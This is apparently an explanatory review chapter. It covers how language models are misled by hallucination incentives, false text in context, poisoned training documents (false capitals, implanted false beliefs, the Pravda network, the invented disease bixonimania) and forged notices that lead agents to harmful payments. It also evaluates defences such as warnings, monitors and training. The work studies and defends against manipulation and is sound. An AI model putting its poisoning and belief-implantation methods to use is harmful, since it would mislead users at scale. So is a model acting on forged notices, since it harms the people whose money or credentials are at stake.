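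Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. This explanation doesn't require any false text in the context. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates, none of which the question had suggested.

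The first half of the argument concerns pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, where half of the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the sorting − |V| / |E| − δ

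Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, nobody could sort the true date from false ones better than a coin toss would, so the sorting error is 50%. There are 364 wrong dates for the one right date, so the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V| / |E|, is close to zero. The model's error rate on this birthday must therefore be close to 100%, unless its probabilities are badly off.

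The number of facts that appear just once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that good predictors will make such errors even under ideal conditions.

The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, so a model can hallucinate without imitating human falsehoods. The proof also doesn't depend on next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues point out that people speak one word at a time too, and they attribute the problem to fitting a model to the distribution of language, though they allow that a particular design can add its own errors. A finished product can still avoid hallucinations. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise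 replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly.

The second half explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know", so guessing always scores higher on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

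This explains invented birthdays and references better than context-following does. It also fits the first step of a snowball, when GPT-4 must answer "Yes" or "No" before working anything out. But it doesn't explain the second step. GPT-4 could usually identify its supporting claims as false when asked about them separately, and DeepSeek could usually do the same for its own scenes. A model doesn't need to guess about claims it can already judge correctly. The proof also gives a minimum error rate averaged over all prompts, so it can't show how much a false claim in a particular prompt raises the risk of error.

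Asking about a claim in a new conversation shows whether the model gets it wrong even without the original context. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 was still wrong about an eighth of its false claims, and GPT-3.5 about a third. By this measure, those errors came from a lack of knowledge.

The references to Hitler fall between the two explanations. GPT-5 probably hadn't learned whether most of the films contained one, so it had to guess. Only 11.6% of them did, so a model with no other information would be right far more often if it guessed no. The question itself must have changed the guess. People who ask about a scene have usually seen it, so for a model that has learned from ordinary conversations, the question is good evidence that the scene exists, and a user's insistence adds slightly more.

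## Do false documents in training data and search results work in the same way?

So far, the forged notice about the university's bank account has been in the model's context when it answered. Suppose the fraudster also posts it on a hundred websites. A developer might collect those pages for pretraining months before anyone asks about the fees, or a chatbot might find one in a web search seconds before it answers. The user could get the same wrong account number either way.

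Earlier, p(y | x, c) stood for the probability of an answer y to a question x in a context c. It also depends on the model's weights, θ:

p(y | x, c; θ)

A false search result enters the model's context, c, and stops having an effect when the conversation ends. Training on a false document changes the model's parameters, θ, which can affect every conversation anyone has with the model.

### Training is not one long read

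It is tempting to imagine pretraining as a model reading the web from beginning to end, so that a false story early on colours everything after it. In practice, developers shuffle the documents, cut them into sequences of a fixed length and process many sequences at once in a batch. For each sequence, the training procedure calculates a loss:

L = −Σ ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1); θ)

The loss is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The procedure then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over the batch:

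θ_new = θ_old − η × (average gradient of L)

The gradient measures how the loss changes with a small change in each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The next batch starts with the updated weights and an empty context. A sequence can hold several short documents, so the forged notice might appear next to a recipe, but because the documents are shuffled, the next one is unlikely to continue the same story.

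The argument from probable continuations therefore applies within a document, where a false opening helps to predict a false ending, but not between documents. One document affects how the model predicts another only by changing the model's weights. Each time a false sentence occurs in training, its words become slightly more probable after similar text, and these increases accumulate with enough repetition.

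The number of false pages needed to mislead a model through its training data depends on how many accurate pages there are. Suppose a model's probabilities matched the frequencies in its training data. If 50 pages gave the wrong date for a famous battle and 5,000 gave the right one, the model would give the wrong date a probability of about 1%. For a battle with only ten accurate pages, the same 50 false pages would raise that to about 83%. Real models do more than count, but a forger should still find it much easier to influence training on an obscure subject.

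### False capitals and a truthful control

Further training can damage a model even when all the training text is true, so measuring the effect of false text requires a comparison with a model trained on true text. For each model that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals, they trained another on the same text with the true capitals. The table shows results for five of their eight models after training on 1,000 statements about each country. Each arrow points from the result with true capitals to the result with false ones.

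| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly, after false training | Picks the false capital in the card game | Picks the true capital in the card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
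| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

All eight models preferred the false capital almost every time when asked directly, but training on false documents raised the share of games that the false capital won by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The rules of the game account for some of this gap. A fixed program asks seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, then picks the card that best fits the answers. Only four of the questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false one usually needs three of those four answers to win. But the gap also appears in individual answers, before the program combines them. On one question that separates the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

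The false text also caused more errors than the false capital's share of the games shows. Gemma picked the true capital 26 percentage points less often but the false one only 10 points more often, so most of its extra errors were other cities. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can arrive at a third city, such as Madrid.

A model can pass a direct test of a fact and still make errors that involve it. After 500 statements instead of 1,000, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital on the direct test in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice moved from the true capital to the false one. On average, the true answer's lead had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, a change that a test recording only the preferred answer would miss.

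### Learning the story without the number

In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, 100 passages from misleading Facebook posts made up less than 2% of the training text and were scattered among unrelated material. The model still learned the claim of arson arrests, even though it had no long run of false text to continue. Of the 15 answers that made this claim, only seven gave the posts' figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13.

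To find out which part of the posts taught the claim, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately:

| Number in the passages | Wording | Answers that assert arrests for arson |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (correct) | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 |
| 24 (correct) | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 |
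| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 |

The model learned the story from the wording alone, even when the number was right. We would expect this if training makes repeated phrases more probable.

In the experiment with the real posts, when asked how many people police had charged, the model answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. But its wrong decisions on questions that depended on whether the number exceeded 50 or 100 rose from 78 out of 96 to 86. The posts can't be the whole cause of these errors, because a model trained on neutral text got 68 wrong.

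A false page no longer affects future answers once it is removed from search results, but leaving false statements out of later training doesn't undo their earlier effect on the model. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, further training on text that left out the affected countries raised the number of answers beginning with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. But where the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected model then picked the right card in only 10.8% of games. Guessing would score 12.5%, and a model given the same correction but no false training scored 88.4%.

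This failure comes from three runs of one model. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. This mix is closer to real web data, where a hoax rarely replaces every accurate page.

### Told once or trained in

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared training and reading directly in *Believe It or Not*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight assistant, 24 false claims, one at a time. In one condition, they put the claim in the instructions at the top of the conversation, using the most convincing of 20 versions. In the other, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that supported the claim, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

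Training models on false claims and putting false claims in their prompts both affected more than direct answers. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied it when writing code for a smart oven. Prompted models also applied the claims they were given to related tasks.

To challenge the claim, the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the trained model mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convince Claude. In a version of the experiment with Qwen3-32B, writing up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently reduce the model's acceptance of the claim.

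This is probably because a false page in the context conflicts with the learned answer but doesn't remove it, so the model still has that answer when someone presses it to reconsider. After thorough training on a plausible falsehood, the weights themselves give the false answer, so the model has much less to fall back on.

Training worked less well on claims that contradict much other knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A classifier built to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements inside a smaller Llama model detected most of the falsehoods. Fake news consists mostly of invented recent events, though, and the classifier missed all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended. It also missed three of five from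 before.

The experiment used forty thousand documents to teach one claim, which is a very large number, and all of them agreed. Because the training was so concentrated, the result doesn't show how a few dozen hoax pages among billions of others would affect a model.

### Believing or playing along

There is also some doubt about whether these tests measure belief. An independent researcher repeated part of an earlier study that used the same training method, with 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly. Four tests, ranging from multiple-choice to open questions, were meant to show whether the model believed this. The researcher then told a copy that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that the claim was true. It scored 100% on all four tests, higher than the trained model, and still scored nearly 100% when told that it had just been trained on something false.

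A model that plays along can therefore look like one that has learned the claim. To tell them apart, the researcher used a claim that would be dangerous to act on, that bleach is a good sports drink, and asked questions in which a user was clearly about to drink some. The best method, instructing the model to pretend, scored only 20%, and the trained model scored lower. Perhaps training hadn't produced anything like belief, or 10,000 documents were too few for such an absurd claim. One reader suggested that the generated documents may have contradicted themselves.

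This objection applies somewhat less to the results of Slocum and colleagues, because their prompted models backed down when challenged, while their trained models didn't. But their prompts were written to convince a model, not to make it pretend, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the trained models were role-playing.

The difference between prompting and training can also shrink. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training one model on generated documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a label containing its fact. The aim was to make any new fact placed in that label work like one learned in pretraining. The method worked almost as well as training on each fact separately on some tests but fell short on others, and it improved with more training facts.

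### Do models learn which sources to trust?

The training loss contains no term for reliability, but a model might still learn something about which sources are reliable. If claims in encyclopedias help predict the text of other documents and claims in chain letters don't, giving more weight to encyclopedias would lower the loss. A false claim in a chain letter might then change the text the model predicts in chain letters without changing its answer to a direct question.

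There is little direct evidence on this. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues as suggesting that models favour trustworthy-looking sources when training documents conflict, and a 2023 study by Kang and Choi as suggesting that they favour the more frequent claim. In Slocum and colleagues' own experiments, the apparent credibility of the documents made little difference to how firmly the model held a false claim. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the generated documents all supported the same claim, so the model had no more trustworthy source to prefer. But it suggests that someone who plants enough false documents may not need to make them look credible.

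### When a search brings in the false page

A chatbot with web access first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, receives pages and adds text from them to its context. Microsoft, for example, says its 365 Copilot assistant turns a user's prompt into a short query for the Bing search engine. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* notes that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search, so one answer may come from the weights and the next from a web page.

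A single false page is one among billions in training data, but in search it only has to reach the top few results for the model to read it. Its influence then depends, as with any text in the context, on the model's tendency to copy, the page's position and wording, and the source it names. A forger needs a page that ranks well for one question, which is easy if nobody else has written about the subject.

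### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that publish millions of articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Some researchers call what the network does "LLM grooming", which means mass-producing false text so that it ends up in training data or search results.

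Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025) gave seven prompts to two OpenAI models in *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods*. GPT-4o cited sites in the Pravda network in five answers and o3 did so in two, although both models could explain that the network spreads disinformation. When asked whether the Bucha massacre was staged, GPT-4o did not report a search and firmly rejected the lie. When asked how well American ATACMS missiles worked in Ukraine, it searched and repeated a false claim from the network. When asked about the April 2025 missile strikes on Sumy, it cited an October 2024 Pravda article about other strikes on the city.

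*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes the alarm. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

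The researchers attribute the Pravda links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 to the researchers' own prompts about claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

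That last step is doubtful, because both explanations predict failures on obscure subjects. As in the fifty-page example, a large number of false articles should have the most effect where there is little else to read. A network that invents a story also creates a void, because newspapers have not yet had a reason to write about something that didn't happen. The researchers acknowledge that somebody can create a void on purpose. Freuden and colleagues, who disagree with them, also found that the models did worse on less discussed topics. The two groups disagree less about how this happens than about how often it happens and who is to blame. In the SMeL Test, o3 failed in the same way with no propagandist involved, using fan fiction almost every time it was the only source.

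Seven prompts are too few to show how often this happens, and a model can cite a page without endorsing it. In the larger test, only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

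Live search was clearly responsible for the linked pages. It is harder to tell whether the models also learned false claims from the network during training. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, going by its published percentages, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. So most of the false answers didn't visibly rely on the network's pages. They could have come from training, other websites or hallucination, which the researchers say they can't fully rule out. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search switched off and compare models whose training data ended before and after the network began publishing.

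### An invented disease

In April 2026 *Nature* reported an experiment that used deliberately false documents on a subject nobody else had written about. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that in early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that no reviewer has checked. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was made up.

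In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the failure mainly to training data. She had planted material about the made-up disease where Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, would collect it for developers to use. She also mentions that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time.

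The dates suggest that the earliest answers probably came from search rather than training. *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), in the Greek newspaper To Vima, dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024 and the start of the project to March. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. Only the blog posts were available when Copilot answered, so the preprints can't have caused its answer. For training to have caused the answer, Microsoft or its supplier would have had to collect a new blog post, train a model on it and release that model within a few weeks, which is very unlikely.

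Still, this is an inference from dates, and there is a third possibility. A model asked about an unfamiliar disease by name may describe it as if it existed, as GPT-5 did with film scenes. A model could have made up everything in the sentence quoted from Copilot from the question alone. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it had found one of the planted texts, unless the question also mentioned it.

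Later answers could have drawn on training data or search results. Osmanovic Thunström describes conversations in which a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. By 2025, the preprints could have entered training data. The medical journal *Cureus* had also published a paper, later retracted, that cited the disease as real, so a search could find a source that appeared independent.

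The jokes in the preprints, such as thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, didn't prevent any of this. Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, quoted in Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, says that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing. If so, the format may have affected the models more than the content did, though the researchers who wrote the *Cureus* paper evidently missed the jokes too.

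In March 2026 Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or a fringe idea. Straight Arrow News reports that by April chatbots seemed to recognize the hoax. OpenAI and Google both pointed to improvements over their older models. News coverage may also explain the change, because a chatbot that searches for the word can now find articles about the experiment. A model without search would need new training to learn that the disease was invented.

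## What makes models less easily misled, and what does it cost?

Every remedy for context-following risks making a model ignore true text as well, because the same tendency lets it use this morning's news and accept a correction. An assistant that treated every message as a forgery would never send a student's fees to the fraudster's account, but it would also keep paying into the old account after the university really had changed banks.

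Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads 100 false claims and 100 true ones, first without and then with a warning about misinformation:

| | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60 | 90 |
| Warning | 30 | 60 |

The warning did not make the model more accurate overall. The model judged 130 claims correctly without the warning (40 false and 90 true) and 130 with it (70 false and 60 true). A test that used only false claims would show that the warning halved the errors, but would miss the drop in accuracy on true claims. If the model had still accepted 90 of the true claims with the warning, it would have judged 160 claims correctly.

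The trade-off is worse when most of the material is true. If only 50 of 1,000 claims are false, the same warning stops the model from accepting 15 false claims but makes it reject 285 more true ones. That might still be worthwhile for payments, where one mistake can be very expensive, but hardly for a news summary.

### Scepticism and discrimination

The warning in this example makes the model more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones, an ability called discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of true items the model accepts against the share of false items it accepts, as the rating required for acceptance falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true item has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and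 1 when every true item is rated above every false one.

Suppose a model rates three genuine notices 4, 5 and 6, and three false ones 2, 4 and 5. Of the nine pairs of one genuine and one false notice, the genuine one is rated higher in six and tied in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (6 + 1) / 9, or about 0.78. If a warning lowers all six ratings by one point, the model looks more cautious, but the AUC is still 0.78.

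### Models that resist users also resist corrections

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests for this trade-off in current models. For half of its questions, a model saw a wrong suggestion after answering correctly. For the other half, it saw the right answer after answering incorrectly. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Opus therefore seems harder to mislead, but it was also much less likely to accept good corrections.

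Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. Although they mentioned only the user, they also made models less likely to follow reliable sources. Across the commercial models, the reduction in sycophancy and the reduction in following reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87.

The researchers then looked for a cause inside two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they found the 1,000 weights (about one in ten million) that contributed most to giving in to the user, and set them to zero. The models gave in less often and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. The partial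 overlap suggests that a better method might reduce one behaviour without reducing the other as much.

Models already take some account of a source's reliability. When a prompt gave a source's past accuracy as a percentage, models were more likely to follow sources with higher percentages.

### General warnings

Kanaan and colleagues, who used false notices to get models to act on messages the models had rated as untrustworthy, also measured how well models distinguish true news from false news. Three models rated 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false and 466 credible news items on a seven-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B gave the credible items an average of 5.7 and the false claims 3.6. The gap between the two averages was 2.1 points for Gemma-2-27B and 2.4 for GPT-4o-mini.

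The gap in ratings between genuine information and stories that language models had written to be misleading was only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Fairly high ratings for these stories were reasonable, because the procedure had selected stories that seemed credible, and most of them were. When two annotators checked 150 of the stories, they classed 114 as true, 28 as impossible to verify, 8 as misleading and none as plainly false. The small gap therefore doesn't show that AI-written misinformation is much harder to detect.

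Extra text can look like a remedy because it makes a model more sceptical, even when the model gets little or no better at telling true text from false. In the same material, an unrelated message in the prompt lowered Gemma's ratings of the AI-written stories by 0.19 points, but it lowered the ratings of genuine information by 0.30. Several kinds of added examples made Llama more sceptical but changed its AUC by less than 0.005.

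The 196 false notices are a better test, because each one really was false and had a genuine counterpart. Kanaan and colleagues tried a plain warning and two "prebunks", which also give examples of misleading text and explain what is wrong with them. Prebunking comes from research on people, in whom exposure to weakened falsehoods is thought to work like a vaccine. All three messages improved the AUC of all five models' ratings, by 0.02 to 0.20.

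The effect on actions was less consistent. In the table, each arrow points from the result without a warning to the result with the plain warning.

| Model | Harmful actions on false notices | Correct actions on genuine notices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
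| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

Gemma-2-27B benefited most clearly: its harmful actions fell by 20 points, while its legitimate ones fell by 7. Neither prebunk did better than the plain warning on any model.

With the warning, Gemini had the lowest rate of harmful actions but lost almost half of its legitimate ones. It had already refused every false request for payments or credentials without the warning, so the entire improvement came from notices about schedules, places and procedures. If one notice in 100 is false, the warning makes Gemini perform 0.22 fewer harmful actions and about 41 fewer legitimate ones per 100 notices. The warning is therefore worth using only if a harmful action is more than about 185 times as bad as a lost legitimate one, or about 35 times for Gemma-2-27B. Going to the wrong lecture room is unlikely to be 185 times as bad.

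Lower credibility ratings don't guarantee safer actions. When the researchers added obvious signs of a scam to the notices, the average rating fell by almost one point, but harmful actions fell by less than 5 percentage points. The models still acted on 65% of the rewritten notices that they had rated 1 or 2. Reminding a model of its own earlier rating helped more, reducing harmful actions by 16 percentage points on average. For Gemma-2-9B, which had hardly responded to the plain warning, harmful actions fell from 83% to 56%. Fully assessing the reminder would also require measuring its effect on legitimate actions.

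### Warnings about a particular text

A general warning applies to genuine and forged messages alike, so a better warning would appear only when something is wrong with the text. Wan and colleagues tried this with Deceptive Intent Shielding, in which a second model reads a piece of evidence and describes the deceptive intent behind it, such as selective quotation. The first model reads this description before it reads the evidence.

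With the subtlest false claims and the most persuasive evidence, GPT-5's average belief score on the five-point scale fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with GPT-4.1 as the analyst, to 3.37 with GPT-5 and to 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B. The score with no evidence was 1.94, so even GPT-4.1 reversed only a little over half of the rise caused by the evidence. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have made it unusually good at recognising the deception.

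The method assumes that a persuasive purpose is easier to detect than a false statement. As a check, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence, and it classified about 99% of the items as directly or indirectly supporting the claim. But good evidence also supports a true claim, so an analyst looking for deceptive intent might find it even in a genuine report by astronomers. Since the experiment included no true claims, the lower scores could come from being better at telling true claims from false ones or just from more scepticism.

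Hu and colleagues did include true claims when they tested their Grounded Monitor, a program that checks whether a set of posts supports a conclusion. For each post, GPT-4.1-mini decides whether it establishes the claim by itself, merely suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant. The program then calculates how strongly the posts promote the claim:

S = (g + a − u) / (n/2, rounded up)

Here n is the number of posts, of which g establish the claim, a suggest it and u count against it. The program limits S to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if S is at least 0.5 and g is 0.

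Suppose three of seven posts merely suggest that an airport has closed, and the other four are irrelevant. S is then 3/4, and the program raises an alarm. If one of the posts were an official closure notice, the program would not raise one.

The alarm adds a message that the claim is unverified, with an instruction to answer "uncertain" instead of "true" if the posts only suggest it. Across four small open-weight models, this raised the share of correct decisions by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with real names of people and places. With invented names and newly written posts, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

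The alarm caught 91.1% of the misleading stories and went off for only 4.4% of collections of ordinary posts. However, those collections were random posts about the same event, and most of the posts had nothing to do with the claim. False alarms are harder to avoid on stories that GPT-4.1-mini built around true claims. About 61% of these stories had no post that established the claim, so the alarm could have gone off for any of them. The average value of S was 0.889, so fewer than about 22% of the stories can have scored below 0.5. Even if all of those were among the 61%, the alarm went off for at least 39% of the stories about true claims.

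The gains in accuracy should also be compared with the score for rejecting every claim. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and counted "uncertain" as correct for a rumour but wrong for a true claim, so rejecting everything would score 158/238, or about 66%. If a model's acceptance of both kinds of claim fell from 80% to 30%, its accuracy would rise by 16 points even though it was no better at telling them apart. With invented names, the four models scored 68% to 77%, which is better than rejecting everything, but not by much. Some of the gain may come from the "uncertain" option itself, which the models didn't have before the alarm was introduced.

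Because the monitor judges posts one at a time, it can't recognise support that takes several steps. In the earlier example of the fire engine and the ambulance, it would class both posts as mere suggestions and warn against a valid conclusion. Hu and colleagues give the example of a plane's rapid descent, which readers may be able to infer only by comparing altitude readings in different posts. They suggest sending such cases to a person, which seems wiser than treating the claim as false, given the number of false alarms.

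### Reasoning and looking things up

Asking a model to reason step by step slightly increased acceptance of rumours in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Reasoning may increase the influence of whatever the context contains, including a good warning. In the analyst experiment, reasoning made Qwen-turbo more responsive to the forged evidence when there were no warnings. With GPT-4.1's warnings, its average score for the subtlest claims fell from 4.05 to 2.71 when it reasoned, the lowest of the four models tested.

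A specific question can be more useful than a general request to think. In the experiment with false notices, leaving out the credibility question raised the rate of harmful actions by 27 percentage points for payments and credentials, but by only 7 for schedules, places and procedures. The question may lead a model to use what it has learned about scams, but it has learned nothing that would help it judge whether a lecture has moved to another room.

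A warning and a request to reason are also both limited because neither gives a model new information about whether the university has changed its account, as a call to the finance office would. There is little direct evidence about how much such independent checking helps. The judge that reviewed several models' accounts of a rumour had only the same posts as those models, and it still accepted most of the rumours. The models in the experiment by Kanaan and colleagues had simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars, but none for checking a notice.

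The SMeL Test gives some indirect support for looking things up. In that test, o3 relied on fan fiction when it had nothing else, but it almost always gave the encyclopedia's figure when it had one. A better source can therefore prevent the error if a search finds one. However, a search on an obscure subject may find only copies of the false story, and a search for a genuine announcement made an hour ago may find nothing.

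### Training a model to resist

Kanaan and colleagues also trained two models to refuse the requests in 249 false notices and carry out those in 249 genuine ones. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on genuine notices only. They then tested all the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages, and on 203 genuine requests.

| Model and test | Harmful actions, untrained | Harmful actions, trained on genuine notices | Harmful actions, trained on both | Correct genuine actions, trained on both |
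|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92% | 98% | 71% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 94% | 99% | 44% | 99% |

The untrained models handled about 98% of the genuine requests correctly. When Llama rated each message first, training on both genuine and false notices cut its harmful actions by 50 percentage points and its legitimate ones by only about one. This improved its ability to tell the two apart much more than any of the warnings did. Training on genuine notices alone made both models act on nearly every attack. A developer who trains an assistant only to complete tasks could easily cause the same problem by accident.

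Users rarely ask for the rating, and the protection was weaker without it. Llama's results without the rating also varied so much between three training runs that the true effect could be zero. The researchers used the same simulated tools in training and testing. They didn't measure whether the training harmed the models' general abilities, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to it.

### Would a different way of generating text help?

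If writing one token at a time caused the weakness, models that write in another way should be harder to mislead. The main alternative is the text diffusion model. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that such a model learns to restore text in which some tokens are hidden, or masked. To write, it starts with every token masked and fills them in over several rounds, without a causal mask. GPT-4 couldn't change its opening "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime, but a diffusion model could in principle change that answer after finding that the factors it gave don't multiply to 9677.

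Ordinary diffusion models don't do this reliably, according to *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Their training gives feedback only on masked tokens, so it doesn't directly teach them to recognise a visible token as wrong. In one example, a model was as confident about an undefined variable in code as about the correct one.

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes remasking, which hides some tokens again so that the model can correct them. This takes extra computation. Raising the number of rounds from 1,024 to 4,096 improved one system's score from 0.40 to 0.66, while autoregressive generation scored 0.76. Commercial diffusion models also tend to write text in blocks, adding them from left to right and storing the earlier ones. A mistake in a finished block could then mislead the model when it writes later blocks, much as it would in an ordinary chatbot.

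Direct tests of diffusion models on false news are hard to find, so predictions must rest on how the models work. They might compound their own errors less, at least within a block. There is less reason to expect them to resist a forged document in the prompt, because their training also rewards restoring text as people wrote it, whether or not it is true. A false opening still helps predict the hidden words in the rest of a false story. UnifiedQA, T5Gemma and RoBERTa all read their input in both directions, yet changes to that input could still lead each to wrong answers.
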